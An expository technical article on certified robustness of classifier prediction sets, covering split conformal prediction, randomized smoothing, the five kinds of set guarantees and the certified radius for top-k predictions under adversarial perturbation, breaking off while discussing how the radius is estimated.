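# Certified robustness of prediction sets and multi-label predictions under adversarial perturbation

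## Classifiers that return sets, and certificates against small perturbations

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, a label from a fixed list. Many classifiers return several labels, which form the input's prediction set. An adversary who can alter the input slightly may be able to remove a correct label from that set or add a wrong one. Certified robustness is the study of proofs that a stated property of the prediction set holds for every alteration within a fixed bound. Researchers first developed such proofs for classifiers that return a single label, and many of the methods for sets adapt randomized smoothing, a technique from that earlier work.

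### Three kinds of prediction set

Most neural-network classifiers compute a score for every label, usually scaled so that the scores sum to one and look like probabilities. A top-k classifier returns the k labels with the highest scores. If the scores for a photograph are cat 0.47, fox 0.42, dog 0.08 and rabbit 0.03, the top-2 set is {cat, fox}. The user fixes k in advance, so the set is the same size for clear and blurred pictures. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) cites recommender systems, web search and commercial image-recognition services as applications where a list of likely labels matters more than the single most likely one.

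In multi-label classification, several labels can be correct at once, such as car, person and bicycle for a street scene. The classifier estimates the probability of each label separately, and a common rule returns every label whose estimate exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, estimates of 0.96 for car, 0.81 for person, 0.38 for bicycle and 0.05 for dog give {car, person}, which contains no wrong labels but misses the bicycle. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, apply this rule to MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that mostly show several objects each. They use labelled data to choose a threshold at which, with 90% confidence, the returned sets contain on average no more than 10% wrong labels.

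A conformal set is built for inputs with one true label, and its size varies with the input. The user chooses an error rate α, and the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. A clear photograph of a fox squirrel might give {fox squirrel}, and a bad one {fox squirrel, marmot, grey fox}. A large set means that the model could not distinguish between the candidates.

### Split conformal prediction

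Split conformal prediction, the most widely used way to build conformal sets, requires a trained model and n labelled examples that were not used in training, called the calibration data. It also requires a conformity score, a number that measures how well a label fits an input, such as the probability the model assigns to the label. Here a higher score means a better fit, as in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025). Angelopoulos and Bates use the opposite sign, which makes no substantive difference.

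The procedure computes the score of the true label for each of the n calibration examples. It then sets the threshold to the largest number that at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of these scores equal or exceed. For a new input, it scores every possible label and returns all labels whose scores are at least the threshold.

Take ten calibration images and α = 0.2, and suppose the true labels score

0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.73, 0.66, 0.58, 0.41, 0.17.

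Since 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, at least nine scores must reach the threshold, so the threshold is 0.41. The photograph with cat 0.47, fox 0.42, dog 0.08 and rabbit 0.03 gets the set {cat, fox}. A photograph with cat at 0.90 gets {cat}. An image on which four labels share the probability about equally gets an empty set, which is odd but counts as a miss and does not violate the guarantee.

This procedure covers the true label at least 80% of the time if the new image is of the same kind as the calibration examples. The score of its true label is then equally likely to land in any of eleven positions relative to the ten calibration scores: above all ten, between any two neighbours, or below all ten. The set misses the true label only when that score lands in one of the two lowest positions, below 0.41, so coverage is 9/11, or about 82%. The "+1" in the formula is the finite-sample correction. Without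 it, the rule would use 80% of ten scores, the threshold would be 0.58, and coverage would be only 8/11, or about 73%. The correction also limits how small an α ten examples can support. For α = 0.05, the rule requires 10.45 scores out of ten, which no threshold satisfies, so the procedure has to return every label.

The same counting argument shows in general that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and Bates credit this theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders. If ties between scores have probability zero, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the sets are not needlessly large for the score in use. The theorem assumes nothing about the model, so coverage is valid even if the scores are random noise. But the sets' usefulness depends on the score, and noise produces random sets of labels that are just large enough to contain the true one with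 the required probability.

The theorem does assume exchangeability. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) defines random variables as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this definition, but the counting argument needs only exchangeability, which makes the new example's rank uniform. Calibrating on the training examples would set the threshold too high, because a network usually fits them better than new ones. The most straightforward formal remedy, given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is to assume that the training set is independent of both the calibration data and the test point.

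The guarantee averages over inputs, so statisticians call it marginal coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the true label for A and never for B have 90% coverage. Coverage of at least 1 − α at every input, called conditional coverage, is impossible to guarantee without further assumptions.

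The coverage guarantee also averages over the draw of the calibration data. The true coverage for a given calibration set may lie below 1 − α. Across calibration sets, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. In the example with ten scores, that distribution has a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. With a thousand calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage typically falls between 0.88 and 0.92. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using about a thousand calibration examples.

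### Perturbations, balls and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err and usually too small for a person to notice. In the worked example, the score for fox exceeds the threshold by 0.01. If the animal is a fox, an adversary can remove the true label from the set by lowering its score by slightly more than 0.01. Attacked inputs are also not exchangeable with clean calibration data, so the ordinary coverage guarantee no longer holds.

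A proof of robustness must specify a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs that the adversary may substitute for a given clean input, usually those within some distance r of it. For images, the distance is most often the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a perturbation with r = 1 could change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25 or a thousand pixels by 8, on the usual range of 0 to 255. For a record made of zeros and ones, the ball might instead limit how many ones the adversary may delete and how many it may add.

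A certificate is a computed proof that a stated property holds for every input in the ball. For a single-label classifier, the property is that the label does not change. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explains that the certificate is sound, meaning that the property holds whenever the certificate succeeds. The certificate need not be complete, so when it fails, the property may still hold and there may be no attack. The certified radius is the largest r for which the proof succeeds.

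In deployment, a defender has only the received input, which an adversary may have perturbed. The defender tries to certify that input. If the proof succeeds, the classifier must give the clean input the same label, because the clean input lies within r of the received one. If the proof fails, the defender abstains. When the allowed perturbations are not symmetric, the certificate must cover the reverse of the adversary's changes. For example, if the adversary can insert words into a text, the certificate must cover deletions.

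Exact methods, which are both sound and complete, translate the network into a logic or integer-programming problem and determine whether a harmful perturbation exists. According to Cohen and colleagues, as of 2019 nobody had shown that these methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and even networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could represent.

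The alternative to a proof is an empirical defence, for which the evidence is that known attacks fail. The most successful as of 2019 was adversarial training, in which the developer searches for harmful perturbations during training and adds the results to the training data. But the failure of known attacks doesn't show that new ones will fail, and once a defence is public, an attacker can design an attack around it. Cohen and colleagues cite several papers in which this happened. In one from 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. In another, from 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated defences that merely obscured the gradients that standard attacks follow. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes empirical defences as still vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided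 they stay inside the ball.

### Randomized smoothing

Certifying a large neural network directly is hard because nobody can describe its decision boundaries in a useful way. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a different classifier. Start with any base classifier. Make many noisy copies of the input by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel independently, run the base classifier on each copy, and count the labels. The smoothed classifier returns the label that comes up most often. (Returning the k commonest labels gives a top-k version, whose certified radius takes more work to derive.)

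Write p for the label probability, the chance that the base classifier returns a given label on a noisy copy of x. Everything rests on one fact: p cannot change quickly as x moves. If the input moves by a distance of at most r, the new label probability lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations.

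This follows from a worst-case argument. Suppose we know only that the base classifier returns the label with probability p when Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions is added to x. The inputs on which it returns the label form a region of input space, and a noisy input falls in that region with probability p. We want to know how far this probability can drop when the centre of the noise shifts by r. The drop depends on how likely each point is under the shifted noise relative to the original noise. For this kind of noise, the ratio depends only on the point's position along the direction of the shift, and it increases in that direction. The region that loses the most probability therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratios, which form a half-space behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift.

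By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from the theory of statistical tests, no other region of share p loses more than the half-space. If we swap a piece of the half-space for an outside piece that was equally likely under the original cloud, the new piece has a higher ratio, so the shifted cloud hits it more often and the region loses less. *UniCR* (2022), a later paper on smoothing, states the lemma in a form that also covers random functions, so the base classifier need not be deterministic.

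The remaining calculation involves only the direction of the shift. In that direction, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the old centre and σΦ⁻¹(p) − r from the new one, so the region has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) after the shift. The upper bound comes from the opposite half-space, which contains the points with the highest ratios. Smaller shifts change the probability bounds less, so both bounds hold throughout the ball.

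In short, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Cohen and colleagues credit this formulation to papers by Levine and colleagues and by Salman and colleagues. It holds for the noisy average of any function with values between 0 and 1, so it applies to conformity scores as well as to votes for a label.

The certified radius follows at once. Let the top label have probability p_A and its closest rival p_B. The top label is safe as long as the lowest value that p_A can fall to stays above the highest value that p_B can rise to, and that is the case for every r below

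R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If p_A = 0.9, σ = 0.5, and one other label has all the remaining probability, then p_B = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, the radius is R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. At a distance of 0.5, the top label has a probability of at least 0.61 and the other label at most 0.39. At 0.64, both probabilities could be 0.5. If the second most likely label had a probability of only 0.05, the radius would increase to 0.73.

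R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier, the half-space from the argument above, that has the same label probabilities at x but whose smoothed version changes its label. A real network is unlikely to be this worst case and may be stable well beyond R, but proving that would take information other than p_A and p_B.

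A larger σ can increase the certified radius, but it lowers accuracy because the base classifier has to recognise the object through more noise. Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy images for this reason, but accuracy still falls. They report results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs under 1,000 labels. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. With σ = 0.25, the classifier labelled 67% of images correctly without an attack, and its certified accuracy at r = 0.5 was 49%. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 cut ordinary accuracy to 57%, but gave the highest certified accuracy at the next two radii they report, 37% at r = 1 and 19% at r = 2. At r = 3, certifying 12% of images required σ = 1, which reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%.

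### Estimating the label probability

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so it is estimated by running the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and counting the number of times, c, that the label appears. This count follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson method turns it into a lower limit for p that is valid at any sample size. The limit is the value of p at which a count of c or higher would have probability exactly α. (This α is the error rate of the sampling and is unrelated to the α of a conformal set.) Jia and colleagues write the limit as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters c and n − c + 1. Replacing p_A with the lower limit and p_B with one minus that limit gives a radius that is too large with probability at most α.

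In the example, 900 appearances in 1,000 copies with α = 0.001 give a lower limit on p of about 0.87 and a radius of 0.56. With 90,000 appearances in 100,000 copies, the radius is 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. Even a unanimous vote gives only a finite radius, because the lower limit on p from n agreeing samples is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ.

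Cohen and colleagues choose the candidate label from 100 samples and then estimate its probability from 100,000 new ones, since using the same samples for both steps would bias the estimate upwards. Prediction sets often need bounds on many labels at once. In that case, Jia and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of the c labels (c is now the number of labels) an error rate of α/c. All the bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − α, but every interval is wider.

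The main complaint against smoothing is the amount of computation it requires. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a single graphics card. Park and colleagues calculate that certifying 50,000 images at that rate would take more than 1,500 hours. Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 samples, but at that sample size the procedure gave no answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

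### Bound propagation and Lipschitz bounds

Two other families of certificates work on the network itself and need no noise. Bound propagation goes through the network layer by layer, computing outer limits on the values that any input in the ball could produce. In the simplest version, every unit carries an interval. If one unit lies in [0.4, 0.6] and another in [0.1, 0.3], a unit in the next layer that computes twice the first minus the second lies in [0.5, 1.1]. If the lowest possible output score of one label exceeds the highest possible score of all others, the label is certified, with certainty and without sampling. However, the bounds can be loose. When two units always take the same value, somewhere in [0.4, 0.6], their difference is zero, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2, and this excess can grow with depth. Related methods treat certification as an optimization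 problem and relax it to one that a computer can solve. All of these methods require access to the network's weights and must be adapted to its architecture. Developers usually train the network with the certificate in mind, which can reduce its expressive power. Cohen and colleagues quote a report on one such method in which many of the network's filters shrank to zero. In 2019 no such method had worked on ImageNet, and Park and colleagues still describe bound propagation as hard to scale to large networks.

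A Lipschitz bound is a constant L such that the output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. If every label's score obeys it and the top score leads by a margin m, no perturbation shorter than m/(2L) can change the top label. Once L is known, the certificate requires only a single pass through the network, but finding a small L is hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each already give 1,024, and a lead of 1 then certifies a radius of only about 0.0005. According to Cohen and colleagues, global bounds of this kind tend to be very loose on expressive networks, while the exact constant near a particular input, which would give a better radius, is intractable to compute in general. The practical solution is to constrain the network during training so that L stays small, although this somewhat limits what it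 can learn. Smoothing can also count as a Lipschitz method, because it gives Φ⁻¹(p) a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any network.

Researchers have since extended deterministic certificates to ImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared smoothing, using 2,000 passes per image, with a deterministic method that Hu and colleagues published in 2023, which needs one pass. At r = 0.14, smoothing certified 56.08% of images with the correct label, against 35.0% for the deterministic method. The two methods used different architectures, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the extra passes improve certification.

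## Five things a certificate can say about a set

A single predicted label is robust if a perturbation can't change it, but a perturbed set can lose a correct label, gain a wrong one, or both. How much each change matters depends on the application. A doctor working from a list of possible diagnoses mainly needs the right one to stay on the list. A driving system that brakes whenever the label "pedestrian" appears also needs protection against an adversary adding that label. Researchers have therefore defined several guarantees, and proving one often proves nothing about another.

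### The five guarantees

Let C(x) be the prediction set for a clean input x, B(x) the perturbation ball around x, and x̃ any input in that ball.

An inclusion guarantee means that a given label l stays in the set throughout the ball, so l ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ in B(x). Jia and colleagues certify this property for top-k sets. Their theorem gives a radius for any label l, correct or not.

An invariance guarantee means that the set does not change: C(x̃) = C(x) for every x̃ in B(x). *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) defines this property for top-k sets and calls it top-k robustness. The ranking within the set may still change.

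An exclusion guarantee means that no label in a named set E appears in the prediction set: C(x̃) ∩ E = ∅ for every x̃ in B(x). This is useful when some mistakes are much worse than others. Leino and Fredrikson give labeling a leopard as a jaguar as an example of an understandable mistake. An exclusion guarantee could permit "jaguar" and still rule out "house cat".

An overlap guarantee means that the prediction set keeps at least e labels from a named set L under every allowed perturbation, that is, |L ∩ C(x̃)| ≥ e for every x̃ in B(x). *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) introduced this guarantee for multi-label classification, where L is usually the set of true labels, and calls e the certified intersection size. The labels from L that remain may differ from one perturbation to another.

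Robust coverage concerns a random test case (X, Y), where Y is the true label of the clean input X:

Pr[ Y ∈ C(X̃) for every X̃ in B(X) ] ≥ 1 − α.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, write the condition this way, with "for every" inside the probability, so coverage must hold against an adversary who looks at each image before choosing how to perturb it. Suppose that for half of all images, slight brightening removes the true label from the prediction set, and for the other half, slight darkening does. Brightening every image leaves coverage at 50%, and so does darkening every image, but this adversary can reduce it to zero. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) expresses the same requirement by letting X̃ be any random input that always lies in the ball, so the perturbation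 may depend on the image and its label.

To see how the guarantees differ, suppose an input's clean set is {A, B} and attacks within the ball can produce {A, B}, {A, C} or {A, B, C}.

| Guarantee | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Holds for A, fails for B | {A, C} lacks B |
| Invariance | Fails | Two of the possible sets differ from {A, B} |
| Exclusion | Holds for D, fails for C | No possible set contains D, but two contain C |
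| Overlap with {A, B} | Holds for e = 1, fails for e = 2 | {A, C} shares only A |
| Robust coverage | Undetermined | It depends on the true labels of many inputs |

This input counts towards robust coverage if the true label is A and against it if the true label is B. Either way, a classifier with 90% robust coverage could behave like this on a particular input. The table also assumes that we know every set an attack can produce, but a certificate may fail to prove some properties that hold.

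### Which guarantees imply which

Invariance is the strongest of the four guarantees that apply to a single input. It combines inclusion of every label in the clean set with exclusion of every other label. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) calls a set "coverage reliable" if an adversary cannot remove a label, "size reliable" if an adversary cannot add one, and "robust" if it is both. The adversary in that paper tampers with the training and calibration data, but the same distinction applies to perturbed inputs. In the example, the change to {A, B, C} violates only size reliability, while the change to {A, C} violates both.

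For top-k sets, certifying that no label leaves is equivalent to certifying that no label enters, because the set always contains exactly k labels. Thresholded multi-label sets and conformal sets can change size, so an adversary may be able to add labels without removing any.

Inclusion is the special case of overlap in which L contains one label and e = 1. If e labels of L are each certain to stay, the overlap is at least e, but the converse is false. For example, suppose L = {A, B} and attacks can produce only the prediction sets {A, C} and {B, C}. Both sets share one label with L, but neither A nor B is certain to stay. An overlap certificate can therefore succeed where an inclusion certificate for any label in L must fail. For top-k sets, overlap can also express exclusion, because a prediction set that always shares k labels with some set S cannot contain any label outside S.

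Robust coverage is the probability that the inclusion guarantee holds for the true label of a random test case. One way to achieve it is to start from ordinary coverage on clean inputs and prove that no adversary can remove a label from any set, so any true label in the clean set stays there. Proving invariance at every input would also rule out removals, but it is a stronger condition than necessary. Robust coverage of 90% does not guarantee anything about a particular input. Without coverage, an invariant set may omit the true label everywhere in the ball.

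### The useless set

A classifier that returns every possible label for every input is useless, but it satisfies all five guarantees except exclusion. Its set contains every named label, never changes, always contains the true label, and overlaps with any L as much as possible. A classifier that always returns the empty set satisfies exclusion and invariance but fails the other three. Invariance is the easiest guarantee for a useless classifier to satisfy, because any constant output satisfies it.

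A certified result therefore needs a second number on which the useless set would do badly. For inclusion in a top-k set, that number is k. With 1,000 possible labels, a proof that the right one stays in the top k is informative if k is 5 but not if k is 900. For overlap, dividing e by k gives a certified precision, and dividing it by the size of L gives a certified recall. Invariance needs some measure of correctness, such as Leino and Fredrikson's verified-robust accuracy for single labels, which counts a test input only if the prediction is both correct and provably stable. An exclusion guarantee should come with coverage or recall, since the empty set excludes everything.

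Robust coverage is usually reported with the average set size. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, compare methods mainly by size because they all guarantee the same coverage. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with ten labels, they found that once they corrected for sampling error, an earlier method's sets grew to almost all ten labels at large radii, which made them nearly useless even though the guarantee still held. Scholten and Günnemann similarly require that reliable sets have ordinary coverage on clean data and stay small, which rules out both the empty set and the full one.

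An adversary may also try to make the sets useless. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that a perturbation can greatly enlarge the set while preserving coverage. A robust coverage guarantee does not prevent this. In the 2024 experiments by Zargarbashi and colleagues, sets were only slightly larger on attacked inputs than on clean ones, but this is evidence only about the attack they ran. Proving that no attack can enlarge the set would require an exclusion guarantee.

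Leino and Fredrikson treat a set as safe to return if no perturbation in the ball can change it, and their classifier abstains if the only safe set is the empty one. The empty set and the full set are the limiting cases of a top-k set, with k equal to 0 and to the number of labels. Neither can change, so a defender can always certify them, but they contain no information about the input. An evaluation can count an abstention as an empty set, which is a miss, or as a full set, which is a success, so a reader needs to know the share of abstentions.

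That share can be large. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels, Leino and Fredrikson's single-label network abstained on 64.0% of test images at a radius of 0.141 and returned a correct, certified label on 28.1%. Leaving out the abstentions would raise the second figure to about 78%. An adversary may also be able to force an abstention, because a perturbed input may be too close to a boundary to be certified even when a certificate at the clean input proves that the underlying prediction cannot change.

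### The true label, the clean prediction and the received input

Guarantees differ in which labels they refer to. Invariance refers to the clean prediction, so if the clean set lacks the true label, the certificate guarantees that the perturbed set will lack it too. Inclusion and overlap can refer to any labels, but published evaluations usually use the true ones. Jia and colleagues, for example, count a test image as certified at radius r if its true label has a certified radius of at least r, and call the share of such images the certified top-k accuracy.

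Leino and Fredrikson object that nobody can issue this kind of certificate for an unlabelled input, because it is about the true label, which is unknown in deployment. They also reject certifying the classifier's top-ranked label instead. A classifier returns k labels because any of them might be correct, so all of them need protection.

The objection is right about deployment, but the benchmark is still valid. A labelled test set can show how often the true label would survive an attack. Ordinary accuracy also requires true labels, as do Leino and Fredrikson's own accuracy measures. However, a user cannot conclude from a certified top-k accuracy of 60% that their own image is one of the 60%.

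Jia and colleagues' theorem applies to any label, so for a single unlabelled image the defender can compute a certified radius for each of the k predicted labels and take the smallest. Leino and Fredrikson suggest this adaptation and note that it amounts to certifying that the set is invariant, because a top-k set that keeps all its labels cannot gain another. If cat, fox and dog have certified radii of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the set is certified as invariant only up to 0.1. Leino and Fredrikson consider this too strict and propose relaxed top-K robustness, which lets the size of the certified set vary from input to input. The separate radii are still useful because, without knowing the true label, the defender can say that if the animal is a cat, no perturbation smaller than 0.9 will remove the correct label.

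Robust coverage avoids the problem by averaging, so only the calibration data need labels. For a new input, the defender returns a conservative set, which contains every label that the ordinary set would contain for at least one possible clean input. The true label is in this conservative set with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee is marginal. Scholten and Günnemann contrast marginal coverage with their notion of reliability, which is pointwise and applies to each prediction set separately.

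The conservative set also shows why the received input matters more for conformal sets than for single labels. A single-label certificate only has to prove that the prediction is the same at the clean and received inputs. Coverage depends on the scores of the clean input, since only the clean input is exchangeable with the calibration data. As Zargarbashi and Bojchevski explain, the defender must reason about those scores without seeing the clean input. Suppose the adversary in the example above sends an input with the ordinary set {A, C}. The defender cannot tell whether the clean set was also {A, C} or was {A, B}, so the conservative set must contain at least A, B and C.

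For records made of zeros and ones, the ball may not be symmetric. The defender then has to swap the limits on added and deleted ones, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. If the adversary may add up to five ones and delete up to two, the defender has to consider the clean inputs reached from the observed input by deleting up to five ones and adding up to two.

### Three sources of probability

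A certificate's "99.9% confidence" and a conformal set's "90% coverage" are probabilities of different random events.

The 99.9% confidence level describes sampling error. Jia and colleagues use a default error rate of 0.001, so their procedure returns a false radius in at most one run in a thousand. The image, the label and the classifier are fixed, and only the noisy copies differ between runs. The 99.9% is therefore not the probability that the label is correct, and the procedure could certify with 99.9% confidence that "fox squirrel" stays in the set for a photograph of a marmot.

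Requiring higher confidence weakens a certificate only slightly. With a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies, lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the certified radius of a single label from about 3.8σ to about 3.6σ. Jia and colleagues found that the confidence level hardly affected certified accuracy. Errors accumulate slowly over many certificates. Three certificates with 99.9% confidence are all correct with probability at least 99.7%. In a test on 500 images, an error rate of 0.001 produces at most 0.5 false certificates on average, and Jia and colleagues give a lower bound on certified accuracy that allows for such errors.

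The 90% is a probability over the draw of the calibration and test data, so the set can miss the true label in one case out of ten even if every computation is exact. Using more noisy copies cannot remove these misses. A smaller α reduces them but generally makes the sets larger. Coverage measured on a finite test set also varies by chance. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) treats this variation as negligible for a million or more test cases. With 400 test cases and a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

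Conformal methods based on smoothing usually have to account for both kinds of error. If the estimated bounds on the scores may fail with probability η, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) calibrate with α − η instead of α. For 90% coverage and η = 0.001, they would calibrate for 90.1%, so that the two error probabilities add up to at most 10%. The first robust conformal method, from Gendler and colleagues (2021), lacked this correction. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) argues that its guarantee is therefore invalid in practice, because the proof applies to exact smoothed scores, which the method can only estimate.

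Coverage probability can also include the randomness of the smoothing noise. In most smoothing methods, the noise causes only sampling error, because the exact smoothed classifier always returns the same set for the same input. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) instead compute each set from a single noisy copy of the input, so the same input can get different sets, and coverage depends on the noise draw. Suppose the true label of a clean image is in the set for 95% of noise draws. By the smoothing bound from the previous section, an attack of size r = σ/2 cannot reduce this below 87%. The method calibrates the sets so that these worst-case probabilities average at least 1 − α.

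This guarantee assumes that the adversary chooses the perturbation before the defender draws the noise. On clean inputs, coverage also holds for any fixed draw of the noise. Under attack, it holds only on average over the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an adversary can break coverage if the noise is fixed, so a system that reused a known random seed would be vulnerable.

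## Keeping one label among the top k

A label stays in the top-k set as long as fewer than k other labels score higher. To remove it, an adversary must raise k other labels above it with one perturbation. This is harder than raising any one of them, because each noisy copy of the input counts toward only one label. Jia and colleagues used this fact in 2019 to derive the first certified radius for top-k predictions. Later certificates for attacks on a few pixels, and for stickers placed on a scene, also use the fact that the adversary must divide its power among the k labels.

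### Bounding the rivals together

Suppose the base classifier returns label l on a noisy copy of the input with probability p_l, and an adversary then moves the input by a distance r. The smoothing bound from the first section guarantees that l still has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − r/σ). To push l out of the top k, the adversary needs k other labels that are each at least as likely as l. The certificate therefore needs an upper bound on the probability of the least likely of those k labels.

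One limit is that a single rival starting with probability p can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). The adversary does best by choosing the k rivals that are most likely at the start, and the least likely of these has the lowest limit.

Considering several rival labels together gives another limit. The smoothing bound holds for any region of input space, including the one where the base classifier returns one of t chosen rivals. If those labels have a total probability of p_S, the total can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_S) + r/σ). The smallest of t numbers is never greater than their average, so the least likely of the t rivals has a probability of at most 1/t of that bound.

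This argument works for every t from 1 to k. For each t, the lowest limit comes from the t least likely of the k strongest rivals. Call this group S_t and its total probability p(S_t). Label l is then certain to stay in the top k as long as

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − r/σ) > min over t = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(S_t)) + r/σ) / t.

The left side falls as r grows and the right side rises, so they are equal at exactly one value of r, the certified radius R_l. The equation uses the minimum because all k limits are valid and the defender may use the lowest. Solving the equation for each t separately and keeping the largest radius gives the same answer. A negative R_l means that l was not in the top-k set before any perturbation.

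When k = 1, only t = 1 remains, and the equation reduces to the standard radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the most likely other label. *Position* (2025) still gives this formula for single labels and reports that worst-case arguments of this kind have certified more than those based on differential privacy or Rényi divergence.

For example, let k = 2 and σ = 0.5, and suppose the base classifier returns "cat" on half of the noisy copies and "fox" and "dog" on a quarter each. The top-1 radius for cat is 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.169. At that distance, cat could fall to 0.368, and either fox or dog could rise to 0.368. Bounding each rival separately therefore gives no larger radius for k = 2 than for k = 1. But fox and dog could not both reach 0.368, since together they hold at most 0.632.

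The joint limit accounts for this by bounding fox and dog together. Their total probability starts at 0.5 and can rise to at most Φ(r/σ), so the weaker of them gets at most Φ(r/σ)/2. Cat keeps at least 1 − Φ(r/σ). These two bounds are equal when Φ(r/σ) = 2/3, which gives r/σ = 0.431 and a radius of 0.215. At that radius, all three labels could have a probability of one third.

The limit on a single label sometimes gives a larger radius than the joint limit. If fox has 0.45 and dog 0.05, the top-1 radius for cat is only 0.031. For k = 2, the joint limit again gives 0.215, since the total is unchanged, but the limit on dog alone gives 0.411. Dog starts so low that lifting it above cat takes a large perturbation, whatever happens to fox. Returning a second label therefore increases the certified radius thirteenfold.

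The joint limit also leads to a simple rule that needs only p_l. A label with a probability above 1/(k + 1) must be in the top k, because otherwise it and k rivals at least as likely would add up to more than one. The radius is therefore never smaller than

σ (Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1))).

With σ = 0.5 and p_l = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.215 for k = 2, 0.337 for k = 3 and 0.484 for k = 5. Each additional label increases the radius by less, and k = 100 gives only 1.17.

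### What "tight" means

Jia and colleagues also prove that R_l is the largest radius anyone can certify from the same probability bounds. For any perturbation longer than R_l, some base classifier satisfies all the bounds at the original input, but its smoothed version drops l from the top k.

The theorem places two conditions on the lower bound for p_l and the upper bounds for its rivals. First, the lower bound for p_l and the upper bounds for the k strongest rivals must add up to at most one. Otherwise those rivals could not all reach their upper bounds together, and the worst case would be impossible. Second, the lower bound for p_l and the upper bounds for all labels other than l must add up to at least one, since every noisy copy gets some label. Both sums are exactly one in the example with cat, fox and dog.

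The proof constructs the harmful classifier by slicing input space at right angles to the perturbation. In the example, with a shift of 0.215, cat gets the half-space that the shift moves away from, which contains half of the noisy copies before the shift and a third afterwards. Fox and dog must split the other half-space so that each has a quarter of the copies before the shift and a third after it. Fox's share after the shift would be 0.26 if it got the slice next to the boundary and 0.40 if it got the farthest slice. Sliding fox's slice outward from the boundary, while keeping its original probability at a quarter, moves its share continuously between these values, so at some position the share is exactly one third. Dog gets the rest of the half-space. For any longer shift, a similar division puts both rivals ahead of cat. With more rivals, the proof repeats this step by induction.

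As with the ordinary radius, a real network may keep the label well beyond R_l, but proving this requires more information than the label probabilities. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds first-order information, meaning how the label probability changes near the input. On the ImageNet models of Cohen and colleagues, this improved single-label ℓ2 certificates only marginally. The gains were significant when distance was measured as the sum of absolute changes, or when the adversary could alter only the red channel. The experiment did not cover top-k sets.

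The theorem is also specific to Gaussian noise. Jia and colleagues leave open which noise distribution would give the largest radius.

### Estimating the radius

In practice, the defender replaces the probabilities with a lower bound for l and upper bounds for the competing labels, all estimated from n noisy copies. These bounds must hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. Jia and colleagues compare two ways of computing them.

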